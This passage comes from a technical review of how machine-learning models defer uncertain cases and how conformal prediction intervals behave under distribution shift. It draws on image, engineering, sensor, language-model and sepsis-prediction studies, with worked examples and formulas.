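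The coverage figures also don't show whether deferral removed the largest errors. In the example with halved intervals, deferring the variable half of the mixes reduces the average squared error of the answers from 20 to 4, but coverage stays at 67% because the intervals for both kinds of mix are too narrow by the same factor. Gustafsson and colleagues report coverage for their deferral rules but not the size of the errors on the answered test images, so disagreement may still have picked out the largest errors on the heart images, even though it did not pick out the intervals that missed. A deep ensemble can therefore have widths that track error, as in the engineering benchmark, even when deferring based on them does not improve coverage.

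### Confident mistakes on distorted images

Rabanser and Papernot tested abstention on CIFAR-10 photographs corrupted at three intensities, and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images. They ranked the images by the classifier's confidence and compared its accuracy at every answer rate with that of a perfect ranking. The gap grew with the intensity of the corruption and was also larger at the new hospital. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy images under shift.

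A growing gap does not by itself show that the ordering has become worse, because the gap also depends on accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of all images that the classifier labels correctly. If the score is random, accuracy is $a$ at every answer rate. A perfect ordering has an average accuracy of

$$\int_0^a 1\,dr + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{r}\,dr = a - a\ln a ,$$

so the average gap for a random score is $-a\ln a$. This is 0.05 when the classifier is right on 95% of images, and 0.37 when it is right on 34%. A score that was useless before the shift and equally useless after it would show a gap seven times as large.

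*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) reports enough numbers to separate the two effects. The researchers tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn a satellite or aerial photograph into features. Each encoder stayed fixed, and a single layer trained on its features chose a label, such as a type of land use. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels, and used the probability of the chosen label as the confidence score. The table shows averages over the encoders and four datasets. Its last two columns apply the formula above to the average accuracy.

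| Test images | Accuracy | Average gap to perfect ordering | Gap for a random score | Share of the random gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 0.146 | 26% |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 0.148 | 0.355 | 42% |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 0.367 | 51% |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 0.285 | 71% |

This rough calculation probably understates the shares in the last column, because accuracy varied between encoders and datasets. It suggests that the ordering became much worse but stayed better than random on average.

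Lehmann and colleagues also deferred the least confident 10% of images at each level of distortion. The gain in accuracy shrank to about zero as the distortions became stronger, and for a few of the most overconfident encoders it was slightly negative. They conclude that confidence-based abstention cannot avoid confident mistakes. Under the heaviest cloud, though, deferring 10% of the images could not have helped much, whatever score was used to choose them. If only 15% of the answers are right, deferring that many can raise accuracy on the rest to 16.7% at most. A model that is usually wrong needs to defer most of its cases, and a person may not be able to label an image that is almost entirely cloud either.

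With a fixed confidence threshold of 90% for answering, the models would still have made many of the mistakes. On average across the distorted images and 15 of the encoders, 9.9% of images were labelled wrongly with more than 90% confidence and had features that had moved by more than the median amount. The share was 14% for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 6% for those trained on everyday photographs.

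The difference between the two groups may come from how their features respond to distortion. Distortion changed the satellite-trained encoders' features less than the other group's, but reduced accuracy about as much in both. The final layer of the satellite-trained encoders therefore received nearly the same input as before and returned nearly the same confidence. Lehmann and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since it rests on correlations across encoders that also differ in size and design. The features of one encoder, Panopticon, changed little, but it was the least overconfident of all.

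Recalibrating on clean images with temperature scaling did not fix the miscalibration under cloud. In the satellite-trained group at cloud level 3, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles of five final layers reduced the overconfidence of some encoders, but they are a weak test of deep ensembles. All five members used the same fixed features, so differences between their predictions could not reflect information the encoder had lost. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the miscalibration under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

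### Detecting an unusual scan and detecting a wrong answer

If confidence fails, a model could defer whenever the input looks unusual. This works only if unusual inputs are also the ones the model gets wrong. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on fetal ultrasound images in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. The clinical task was to identify whether an image showed the standard view of the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. Accuracy fell on images from another site, and further on images taken with simpler scanners at African clinics.

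The researchers trained networks for this task and for three others: recognising the scanner model, the type of image file, and the mother's body-mass group. With eight ways of measuring uncertainty, including Monte Carlo dropout and a light version of an ensemble, and five random seeds, this made 160 models. They used the uncertainty of each model in two tests:

1. **Detection.** Does the score separate images of the original kind from images of a new kind?
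2. **Abstention.** If the view-recognising network defers the images with the highest scores, how accurate is it on the rest? They measured this over the whole range of thresholds.

When image quality changed, the networks trained to recognise scanners detected the shift best under almost every measure of uncertainty. But their scores were worse for deciding when to abstain than those of the networks trained on the clinical task. When the new images showed other parts of the body, the clinical networks detected the shift best on one dataset and were slightly worse than the scanner networks on the other.

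Wong and colleagues suggest that a classifier does not necessarily fail on images from a different dataset. A clear picture of a femur from an unfamiliar scanner is easy to recognise, and deferring it wastes a clinician's time. If a clinic replaces all its scanners, a score that responds to the scanner will be high for every image and give little help in choosing which ones to defer. They recommend judging a score by detection when the aim is to notice that the data have changed, and by abstention when the aim is to refer doubtful cases to a clinician.

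The heart images in the study by Gustafsson and colleagues show the same difference in a regression task. Feature density flagged many of them as unusual, but the intervals for those images missed the true value only slightly more often.

### Why the results seem to conflict

These experiments differ in what the model predicts, how they choose the cases to defer, and how they measure success:

| Study | Prediction | Score | Cases deferred | Measure |
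|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawal and colleagues | Quantity | Interval width | None, order only | Size of the error |
| Gustafsson and colleagues | Quantity | Predicted variance, disagreement, feature density or neighbour distance | Those above a threshold set on source data | Interval coverage |
| Rabanser and Papernot | Label | Confidence | Every share of the shifted data | Accuracy |
| Lehmann and colleagues | Label | Confidence | Every share of the shifted data, and the lowest 10% | Accuracy |
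| Wong and colleagues | Label | Eight kinds of uncertainty | Those above each possible threshold | Accuracy |

The deep ensemble's correlation of 0.65 measures only how well interval width ranks cases by error within the shifted data. It supports deferring a fixed share of cases, such as sending the engineer the fifth of today's orders with the widest intervals. It does not justify keeping a width threshold set before the shift, because the same width goes with a larger error after the shift.

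The correlation may also depend partly on the kind of shift. In the concrete data, the shifted specimens range from 56 to 365 days old. Both the error and the disagreement between networks tend to grow as the model extrapolates further, so width can rank the specimens by error well, though their age might rank them just as well. The heart images all come from the same later moment in the heartbeat, so they have no such gradient, and disagreement did not identify the misses among them.

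A classifier's confidence also responds differently to extrapolation than the width of a regression interval does. Let $d$ be the difference between a network's raw outputs for two labels. The probability of the preferred label is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} ,$$

which approaches 1 as $d$ grows. Suppose three networks extrapolate to differences of 5, 8 and 11. For a regression model, a spread of this size could widen the interval considerably. Here the three probabilities are 99.3%, 99.97% and 99.998%, and their average is 99.8%. The networks disagree about $d$, but the ensemble is almost certain of the label. An ensemble of classifiers becomes less confident mainly when its members prefer different labels, as they may have done on the corrupted ImageNet photographs, where the prediction sets grew much larger.

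Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on distances between features instead of confidence, though they did not test this. It can work well when the shifted cases lie outside the training range, as the synthetic images show. But if an encoder's features hardly change when cloud covers an image, that image may not be far from the training data in feature space. A distance computed from the inputs also cannot reveal a purely conditional shift. For example, after the producer changed slag supplier, every one of these rules would still let the model answer on a familiar recipe.

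## Can conformal prediction restore coverage after a shift?

Conformal prediction sets the size of a model's intervals from its errors on held-out cases. After a covariate shift, it can restore coverage by giving more weight to the held-out cases that resemble the new ones, if there are enough such cases. After a conditional shift, restoring coverage requires outcomes measured since the change.

### Split conformal prediction

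The standard version, split conformal prediction, works as follows for a nominal coverage of $1-\alpha$:

1. Train the model on part of the data and hold out the other $n$ cases.
2. Give each held-out case a score, such as its absolute error $S_i = |y_i - \hat f(x_i)|$.
3. Sort the scores and let $q$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.
4. For a new case, return the interval $\hat f(x) \pm q$.

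With 99 held-out mixes and a nominal coverage of 95%, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. With only 18 mixes, $k$ would be 19, but there is no 19th error, so the interval has to be infinite. A finite 95% interval therefore needs at least 19 held-out cases.

To wrap the method around a deep ensemble or a dropout network, the developer divides each error by the standard deviation $\sigma_*(x)$ that the network predicts for that case:

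$$S_i = \frac{|y_i - \mu_*(x_i)|}{\sigma_*(x_i)}, \qquad \text{interval: } \mu_*(x) \pm q\,\sigma_*(x).$$

The factor $q$ replaces the usual 1.96. If $q$ is 2.2, the interval for the familiar mix grows from ±6.2 to ±7.0 MPa, and the interval for the unusual mix grows from ±9.8 to ±11 MPa. Like the recalibration methods described earlier, this step keeps the intervals in the same order of width.

The coverage guarantee needs only one assumption, that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to be the smallest of the $n+1$ scores, the second smallest, and so on. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new score is among the $k$ smallest. Without ties, this has probability

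$$\frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha .$$

With 99 held-out cases, the probability of coverage is exactly 95/100. The argument holds no matter how bad the model is, because large held-out errors produce wide intervals.

The 95% is an average over all the held-out samples the developer might have drawn. The released intervals depend on only one of those samples, and with 99 cases in the sample, their true coverage varies with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

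### What a shift breaks

After a shift, the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. Suppose the held-out errors have a standard deviation of 3 MPa, so $q$ is about 5.9 MPa. If the errors on new mixes are three times as large, the same interval contains only about 49% of outcomes.

Measured losses in coverage range from small to severe. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) predicted the noise made by aircraft wing sections and simulated a covariate shift by resampling the test data. Coverage of the 90% intervals fell from 90.2% to 82.2%. In *Empirically Validating Conformal Prediction on Modern Vision Architectures Under Distribution Shift*, Kasa and Taylor (2023) tested several conformal methods on large image classifiers and found that shifts greatly reduced their performance and broke the coverage guarantee.

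In the engineering benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, the three unweighted conformal methods averaged 89% to 94% coverage under the mild shift and 48% to 75% under the severe one. On buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, the two tree-based methods covered only 3% and 4% of cases. The held-out errors all came from buildings with at most 25% glazing, so they contained no information about the correction needed.

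### Weighting the held-out errors

Tibshirani and colleagues proposed a repair for covariate shift. Each held-out case gets a weight equal to the ratio of the target density to the source density at its input,

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)} .$$

If slag-rich mixes are five times as common among new orders as in the source data, each slag-rich error counts five times. The new case also has a weight. After division by the total, the shares are

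$$p_i = \frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{\text{new}} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(x_j) + w(x)} .$$

The threshold $q(x)$ is the smallest value for which the held-out cases with scores up to $q(x)$ have a combined share of at least 95%. The new case's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite.

The proof adapts the ranking argument. If we know all $n+1$ cases but not which one is new, then without a shift each is equally likely to be the new one. With a covariate shift, the probability that case $i$ is the new one is proportional to $w(x_i)$. The new score therefore falls at or below the weighted 95% point with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee requires the exact weights, an unchanged relation between input and outcome, and source data that include every kind of input found in the target data.

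If the new case's own share exceeds 5%, the held-out cases together have a share below 95%, so no finite threshold is large enough for a 95% interval and the method returns an infinite one. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives this as the exact condition.

Suppose slag-rich mixes make up a tenth of the source data and half of new orders. Their weight is $0.5/0.1 = 5$, and the weight of an ordinary mix is $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$.

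| New mix | Held-out mixes | Total held-out weight | New mix's share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18 ordinary, 2 slag-rich | 20 | 2.7% | Finite |
| Slag-rich | 18 ordinary, 2 slag-rich | 20 | 20% | Infinite |
| Slag-rich | 180 ordinary, 20 slag-rich | 200 | 2.4% | Finite |

With 20 held-out mixes, the method defers every slag-rich order, because two slag-rich errors are too few to show how large such errors can be. With 200, it gives an interval for these orders, but that interval still depends on very few cases. If the largest error belongs to a slag-rich mix, the half-width is the second-largest of the 200 errors.

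An infinite interval always contains the outcome, so it counts toward the 95% guarantee. Coverage among the answered cases can be lower than 95%. By the worst-case formula given earlier for deferral, $1 - 0.05/r$, a method that answers 46% of cases could have only 89% coverage on those cases and still meet the guarantee.

In practice, the weights are unknown, but a developer with unlabelled target inputs can estimate them by training a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. The estimated weight is $\hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$, where $\hat p(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ comes from the target data. In the wing experiment, estimated weights brought average coverage to 91.0%, about the same as the 90.8% with exact weights, though the data had only five features. When the classifier was a random forest, it sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight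 infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make the held-out data less informative. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2} .$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals $n$ when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one case has almost all the weight. In the concrete example, 20 held-out mixes have an ESS of 7.2 and 200 have an ESS of 72. Tibshirani and colleagues checked the measure by running the unweighted method on unshifted data, with the number of held-out cases reduced to the ESS. Coverage then varied from trial to trial about as much as it did for the weighted method.

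Pournaderi (2026), in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, worked out how much the coverage of the released intervals varies in large samples. Let $K^2$ be the average of $w(x)^2$ over the source data, so that the ESS is about $n/K^2$. Let $A$ be the average over target cases of $w(x)$ for outcomes outside the interval and zero for those inside. For 95% intervals, his formula gives a variance of approximately

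$$\frac{0.95^2 A + 0.05^2 (K^2 - A)}{n} .$$

In the concrete example with 200 held-out mixes, the standard deviation is 2.6 percentage points if both kinds of mix have the same miss rate, compared with 1.5 points for 200 equally weighted cases. It rises to 3.4 points if all the misses are slag-rich mixes, although the ESS is still 72. The ESS therefore understates the problem when the rare, heavily weighted cases also have the largest errors.

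A developer who wants a guarantee for the specific intervals they release can set a higher nominal coverage. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) calculates how much higher it must be and extends the result to estimated weights.

### Weighted intervals in the engineering benchmark

Lawal and colleagues estimated the weights with a classifier and applied them to conformalised quantile regression. Boosted trees predict the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, and the held-out errors determine how much to widen the band between them. The table gives coverage only for the cases that the method answered.

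| Dataset | ESS, mild shift | Abstained | Coverage | ESS, severe shift | Abstained | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% | 60 | 97% | 67% |
| Buildings | 12 | 54% | 94% | 47 | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% | 46 | 95% | 93% |
| Yachts | 7 | 76% | 90% | 10 | 100% | – |
| Naval turbine | 130 | 0% | 94% | 86 | 100% | – |
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 96% | 367 | 37% | 97% |
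| Air quality | 125 | 0% | 97% | 33 | 68% | 95% |

Under the mild shift, the weighted intervals had 95% coverage on average and 91% in the worst group. On the six datasets other than the jet engines, coverage was 95% on average and 92% in the worst group with weights, compared with 91% and 83% without them. Part of this gain may come from leaving out hard cases, since the weighted method abstained on some of them and the unweighted method answered them all.

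Under the mild shift, the method deferred more often when the ESS was low. It answered almost every case on the four datasets with an ESS above 120, but deferred on three-quarters of the cases in the yacht dataset, where the ESS was 7. Without any shift, it still deferred on 31% of the yacht cases because the held-out set was small.

More accurate weights would not have helped. Lawal and colleagues created the mild shift themselves, so they could calculate the exact weights for six datasets. The method abstained on 28% of cases with exact weights and 26% with estimated weights, and coverage was about the same. On the concrete data, the exact weights were more uneven, with an ESS of 28 instead of 38. Pournaderi's theory also allows estimated weights to do better than exact ones, because the coverage of the released intervals can vary less when the estimate uses the held-out inputs themselves.

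Under the severe shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% in the five datasets that required extrapolation. Abstaining is right where source and target inputs do not overlap. On the concrete dataset, however, the method gave intervals for about 8 specimens in each run, and only 67% of those intervals contained the specimen's strength. All of these specimens were older than any in the source data, so their exact weights were infinite and the method should have deferred them. But the classifier had given a few of them finite weights, so their intervals relied on errors from younger concrete.

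This did not show up in the ESS, which was higher on concrete under the severe shift (60) than under the mild one (38). The ESS depends only on the held-out cases' weights relative to each other. If those cases are all equally unlike the new case, their weights are equal and the ESS is high. A developer also needs to check the new case's own share of the total weight.

For the jet engines and the air-quality sensor, the inputs were familiar but their relation to the outcome had changed. The method answered 63% of these cases for the engines, with 97% coverage, and 32% for the sensor, with 95% coverage. These are good results, but the guarantee does not apply to them.

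### More answers from fewer relevant cases

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) is designed to avoid extreme weights. It chooses weights between 0 and a fixed maximum, without estimating densities, so that the weighted held-out inputs resemble the target inputs on average. In a selective version, the developer sets a minimum answer rate, and the method leaves unanswered the target cases that it cannot match with held-out ones. When predicting properties of molecules, the approach more than halved the gap between actual and nominal coverage compared with earlier methods.

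Their theorem shows how much data such a correction can need. With 95% confidence, the difference between actual and nominal coverage is at most

$$\text{remaining mismatch in the inputs} + \frac{6.2}{\sqrt{\text{ESS}}} .$$

At an ESS of 100, the second term alone is 62 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points requires an ESS of about 15,500. The bound covers the worst case, so actual errors are usually far smaller, but it is too loose to give a useful guarantee at the sample sizes in the engineering benchmark.

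Small samples also led to abstention in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026), whose method accepts a threshold only if it is 95% certain to keep the error rate below a limit. In a simulated labelling task, the method found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials with 10 held-out cases (an ESS of about 7), but found one in every trial with 250. Two methods that ignored the shift always returned a threshold, but by 100 cases they exceeded the error limit in almost every trial, because more data had made them converge on the wrong threshold.

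### Holding out whole engines

Exchangeability can fail even without a shift if the data contain repeated measurements of the same unit. In the jet-engine data described earlier, holding out random rows instead of whole engines lowered the conformal methods' coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points and made their intervals 10% to 30% narrower.

The loss of coverage is hard to notice because the narrower intervals look like an improvement, and a test on other rows from the same engines would show good coverage. Weighting by input density does not correct it, since the sensor readings of old and new engines can be similar.

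### How much coverage can a shift cost?

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, derived a limit on the loss that holds for any kind of shift. Their method gives each held-out case a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which the developer fixes in advance, for example by giving recent cases more weight. The new case has weight 1. Let $\tilde w_i$ be the weights after division by their total, and let $d_i$ be the total variation distance between the distributions of case $i$ and the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those that never overlap. If the cases are independent,

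$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - 2\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde w_i d_i .$$

A sharper version compares only the distributions of the errors, so a change in an ingredient does not lower the guaranteed coverage if the model ignores that ingredient and it has no effect on strength.

The formula also shows why reweighting the inputs cannot repair a conditional shift. Suppose the producer switches slag supplier and every held-out case is equally far from the new ones, with $d_i = d$. The limit on the coverage loss is then $2d$ times the held-out cases' combined share of the weight, however the developer divides that weight among them. The developer can reduce this limit only by moving weight to the new case, which eventually makes the interval infinite.

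The bound assumes fixed weights, but weights based on inputs have the same problem. They change how much each recipe counts, while the errors recorded for it still come from the old slag. If the new slag weakens every mix by 10 MPa and errors have a standard deviation of 3 MPa throughout, intervals of ±5.9 MPa contain about 9% of outcomes, however the recipes are weighted.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a system that detects when the inputs to a classifier of harmful text have changed and then reweights the held-out scores. The shift in its evaluation was extreme, since all the held-out examples were harmless and all the examples after the shift were harmful. Reweighting the harmless examples therefore could not show how the classifier scores harmful ones.

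Outcomes measured after the change help restore coverage. If the developer gives a case from $j$ steps ago the weight $\rho^j$, and the last sudden change was $k$ cases ago, the loss of coverage is at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho = 0.99$, this bound is 37 percentage points 100 cases after the change and 5 points after 300. A smaller $\rho$ lowers the bound faster, but the share of the total weight given to the case being predicted is always more than $1 - \rho$. At $\rho = 0.95$, that share exceeds 5%, so every 95% interval is infinite.

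Barber and colleagues tested these weights on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. Ordinary conformal prediction had 85.2% coverage at a nominal 90%. The weights raised it to 89.0% and made the intervals about 7% wider. When the prediction model also gave more weight to recent data, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were narrower than those from ordinary conformal prediction, because the predictions had improved.

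The bound is of little use as a test because nobody can calculate the distances for a future case. It also does not show whether coverage will be above or below 95%. If outcomes become less variable, for example, coverage rises above 95%.

### Adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, made no attempt to model the shift. Their method widens the intervals after a miss and narrows them slightly after a success. At step $t$, it builds a conformal interval with nominal coverage $1-\alpha_t$, observes the outcome and updates

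$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is the step size.

With a target miss rate of 5% and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.00475 and a success raises it by 0.00025, so 19 successes cancel one miss. If the new slag makes every interval miss, $\alpha_t$ falls from 0.05 to below zero after 11 misses, and the next interval is infinite. A larger step reacts faster but makes the widths fluctuate more.

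The long-run guarantee follows from the update rule alone. Once $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the interval is infinite, cannot miss, and $\alpha_t$ rises again. Once it is above 1, the interval is empty, must miss, and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^T \text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T} .$$

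This bound holds for any sequence of data, including conditional shifts. With the values above, the right-hand side is about $191/T$. After 1,000 outcomes, the guarantee still allows a miss rate of 24%, and the bound falls to 1 percentage point only after about 19,000 outcomes.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of stock prices. Intervals with fixed settings failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the updates, coverage over two-year windows stayed as close to 90% as it would if each interval had an independent 10% chance of missing. They examined 12 stocks and showed results for four on which the fixed method clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all 12.

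The guarantee applies only to average coverage over time, which leaves out much that matters for deferral. A sequence in which 95% of the intervals are infinite and 5% are empty would satisfy it. All the misses could fall on slag-rich orders, or in the weeks after a change. The rule adjusts a single number for all cases, so it can restore the scale of the intervals but does not improve their ranking on a given day. It also needs each outcome before it sets the next interval, and strength test results take 90 days to arrive.

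Later methods adjust faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on coverage over shorter periods without requiring the developer to know the size of the shift. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method that also revises the errors recorded for past cases as new data arrive, and keeps the long-run guarantee. Lawal and colleagues suggest testing such methods on their air-quality data, because coverage there fell in the first weeks and stayed low. It is still unknown how few new measurements would restore that coverage.

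### Returning no interval at all

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Decomposition-Based Modular Conformal Prediction for Two-Stage Modeling*, developed a method for pipelines of two models that can withdraw its intervals altogether. A concrete producer might use one model to estimate how reactive a batch of slag is and a second to predict strength from that estimate. For each held-out case, the method records two quantities:

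- $R_2$ is the second model's error when it receives the true reactivity.
- $\Delta R_1$ is the change in the size of that error when it receives the first model's estimate instead.

The total error is never more than $\Delta R_1 + R_2$. The interval extends to each side by

$$a\,Q(\Delta R_1) + b\,Q(R_2),$$

where $Q$ is a high quantile of each quantity, and $a$ and $b$ are factors between 0 and 1. The method tries many pairs of factors on a further set of labelled cases. It keeps a pair only if a statistical test, corrected for the number of pairs, shows that the miss rate is below the target. If no pair passes, it returns no interval, which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible sign that the shift is too large and the models need retraining.

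An empty result can also mean that there are too few cases. In a test for a miss rate below 5%, a pair with no misses in $n$ cases has a $p$-value of $0.95^n$, which is below 0.05 only when $n$ is at least 59. With fewer cases, no pair could pass at that level, with or without a shift. Zhang and colleagues allow a tolerance, and testing for a miss rate below 10% would lower the minimum to 29 cases, before the correction for multiple tests. To detect a shift, the test must also include outcomes from after it.

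An adaptive version repeats the test on a sliding window of recent data and increases the factor for whichever model has caused more of the error. Zhang and colleagues used it to forecast American used-car prices, which rose sharply after the pandemic disrupted supply chains in 2020. The adaptive version maintained coverage better than three other adaptive methods, but its intervals were 21% wider on average than those of Gibbs and Candès's method. When a covariate shift affected the whole pipeline, all the methods had similar coverage and widths.

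## What happens to a deferral rule after release, and how can failure be noticed?

A threshold fixed before release can defer more cases than the available people can review, or it can let errors through because the intervals stayed narrow. The disagreement rule that Gustafsson and colleagues tested, meant to defer about 5% of images, failed in both ways. It deferred 43% of the aerial photographs of rural Austria. It deferred only 5% of the tissue images from other hospitals, and the 90% intervals contained the true value for just 56% of the tissue images it did not defer.

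### More deferrals than people can review

Suppose the concrete producer receives 100 orders a day and the engineer can review 20. When slag-rich mixes make up a tenth of orders, the rule defers 10 a day. If these mixes rise to half of orders, the rule defers 50, and the backlog grows by 30 orders a day. The engineer can then spend less time on each order, or the producer can raise the threshold and let the model answer on mixes the rule was meant to defer.

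Either choice can raise the total error rate even if the model gets no worse. Suppose 3% of the model's answers are wrong both before and after the change, while the engineer is wrong on 2% of orders with enough time and 10% when rushed. The total error rate is $0.9 \times 3\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 2.9\%$ before the change and $0.5 \times 3\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 6.5\%$ after it. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns companies' decisions to deploy AI agents, therefore evaluates human review as part of the system, including its reliability and cost.

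The deferral rate on source data is a poor guide to how often a model will defer after release. In the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, weighted conformal prediction abstained on 1% of unshifted concrete cases and 97% of cases under the severe shift. A concrete producer who had planned for one deferral in 100 would need another way to handle almost every order, such as a cautious default strength.

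### A winter of narrow intervals

The air-quality data come from a device that stood on an Italian city street between March 2004 and April 2005. The model estimated the carbon monoxide concentration from five metal-oxide sensors, the temperature and the humidity. A certified analyser next to the device recorded the true concentration. For their month-by-month replay, Lawal and colleagues scored all 2,573 hours after the switch on 1 December.

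The deep ensemble's winter coverage of 77% to 84%, reported earlier, fell between the Gaussian process's 69% to 74% and conformalised quantile regression's 86% to 93%. On held-out hours from before December, every method in the replay had coverage of 93% to 97%, so testing on those hours would not have revealed the winter drop.

At 80% coverage, the ensemble's interval misses the true value in about five hours of each day, instead of about one at 95% coverage. If the errors are normally distributed, the intervals extend only 1.28 standard deviations to each side and would have to be about 50% wider to contain 95% of outcomes. Nobody has tested how many of the missed hours a width threshold would have deferred.

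The replay was possible only because the analyser kept running. In ordinary use, a cheap sensor replaces the analyser, so nobody would have seen the misses.

### Thresholds that should limit the error rate

A developer can also choose a threshold to keep the error rate among answered cases below a target. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested such thresholds on language models that choose from a list of options, for example to route a support request. These models return a probability for each option instead of an interval. The main experiments used two small open models, the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

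For a target of 10%, most of the rules set their thresholds as follows:

1. Order the candidate thresholds from strictest to most permissive.
2. For each one, calculate an upper 90% confidence limit for the error rate among the labelled cases it would answer.
3. Stop at the first threshold whose limit is not below 10%, and use the last one that passed.

This limits the error rate, with 90% confidence, on new cases like the labelled ones. Saeed and colleagues then applied the thresholds to nine shifted datasets. The shifts included new subject areas, different frequencies of the correct answers, requests that no option covered, and altered lists of options. With three training runs per model, each rule had 27 tests.

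| Rule | Tests over 10% error, 0.6B model | Answer rate | Tests over 10% error, 4B model | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal set contains one label | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 9 of 27 | 73.8% |
| Highest probability | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| Learned uncertainty score | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 3 of 27 | 55.8% |
| SHIFT-JEV | 4 of 27 | 33.3% | 6 of 27 | 60.1% |
| SHIFT-JEV score, stricter threshold | 3 of 27 | 32.8% | 2 of 27 | 52.7% |

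The conformal rule did not use the three steps, and it limits misses among all cases rather than errors among answered cases. The highest probability and the learned score ranked errors about equally well, so they differed mainly in scale. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one probability threshold does not suit both a task with four options and a task with 77. The learned score takes the number of options into account.

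The rule in the last row uses two thresholds, one from ordinary data and one from two other datasets that stood in for a shift, and applies the stricter one to every case. For the larger model, this reduced the number of tests over the target from six to two and lowered the answer rate by 7.4 percentage points. The researchers found this rule while analysing their results and say it needs confirmation on other shifts. The 27 tests also share test cases, so the counts are only a rough guide to how often a rule would fail elsewhere.

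With a target error rate of 5%, SHIFT-JEV never exceeded the limit, but only because it answered almost nothing. In five of the six runs, no threshold passed on the ordinary data, so the model deferred every case. The labelled sample contained 60 to 350 answered cases, too few to show an error rate below 5% unless the observed rate was below about 2% to 3%.

### A sepsis model in two emergency departments

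COMPOSER, a model in live use at UC San Diego, predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. It uses conformal prediction to compare each patient's features with stored examples from patients with and without sepsis (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*). If the features are too unlike both groups, the model labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no prediction.

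On past records with more than 6 million prediction times, COMPOSER abstained about 20% of the time for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. It abstained throughout the critical period for a median of 1.1% of septic patients across the study's patient groups.

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports COMPOSER's first five months in two emergency departments, from December 2022. The model sent about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse, and nurses left 5.9% unacknowledged. Among patients with sepsis, 9.5% died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted would have died without COMPOSER. The study was not randomised, and the reduction was significant at only one of the two hospitals. It also measured the effect of the whole alert system, so it does not show what abstention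 contributed. The main text gives no abstention rate for live use.

COMPOSER abstains to prevent false alarms and does not refer the patient to anyone. Nurses receive an alert when the risk score is high, so an indeterminate case apparently creates no task for them. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how staff should treat such a case differently from one with a low score. Abstaining without an alert keeps the workload down but relies on usual care to find any sepsis in the cases the model did not assess.

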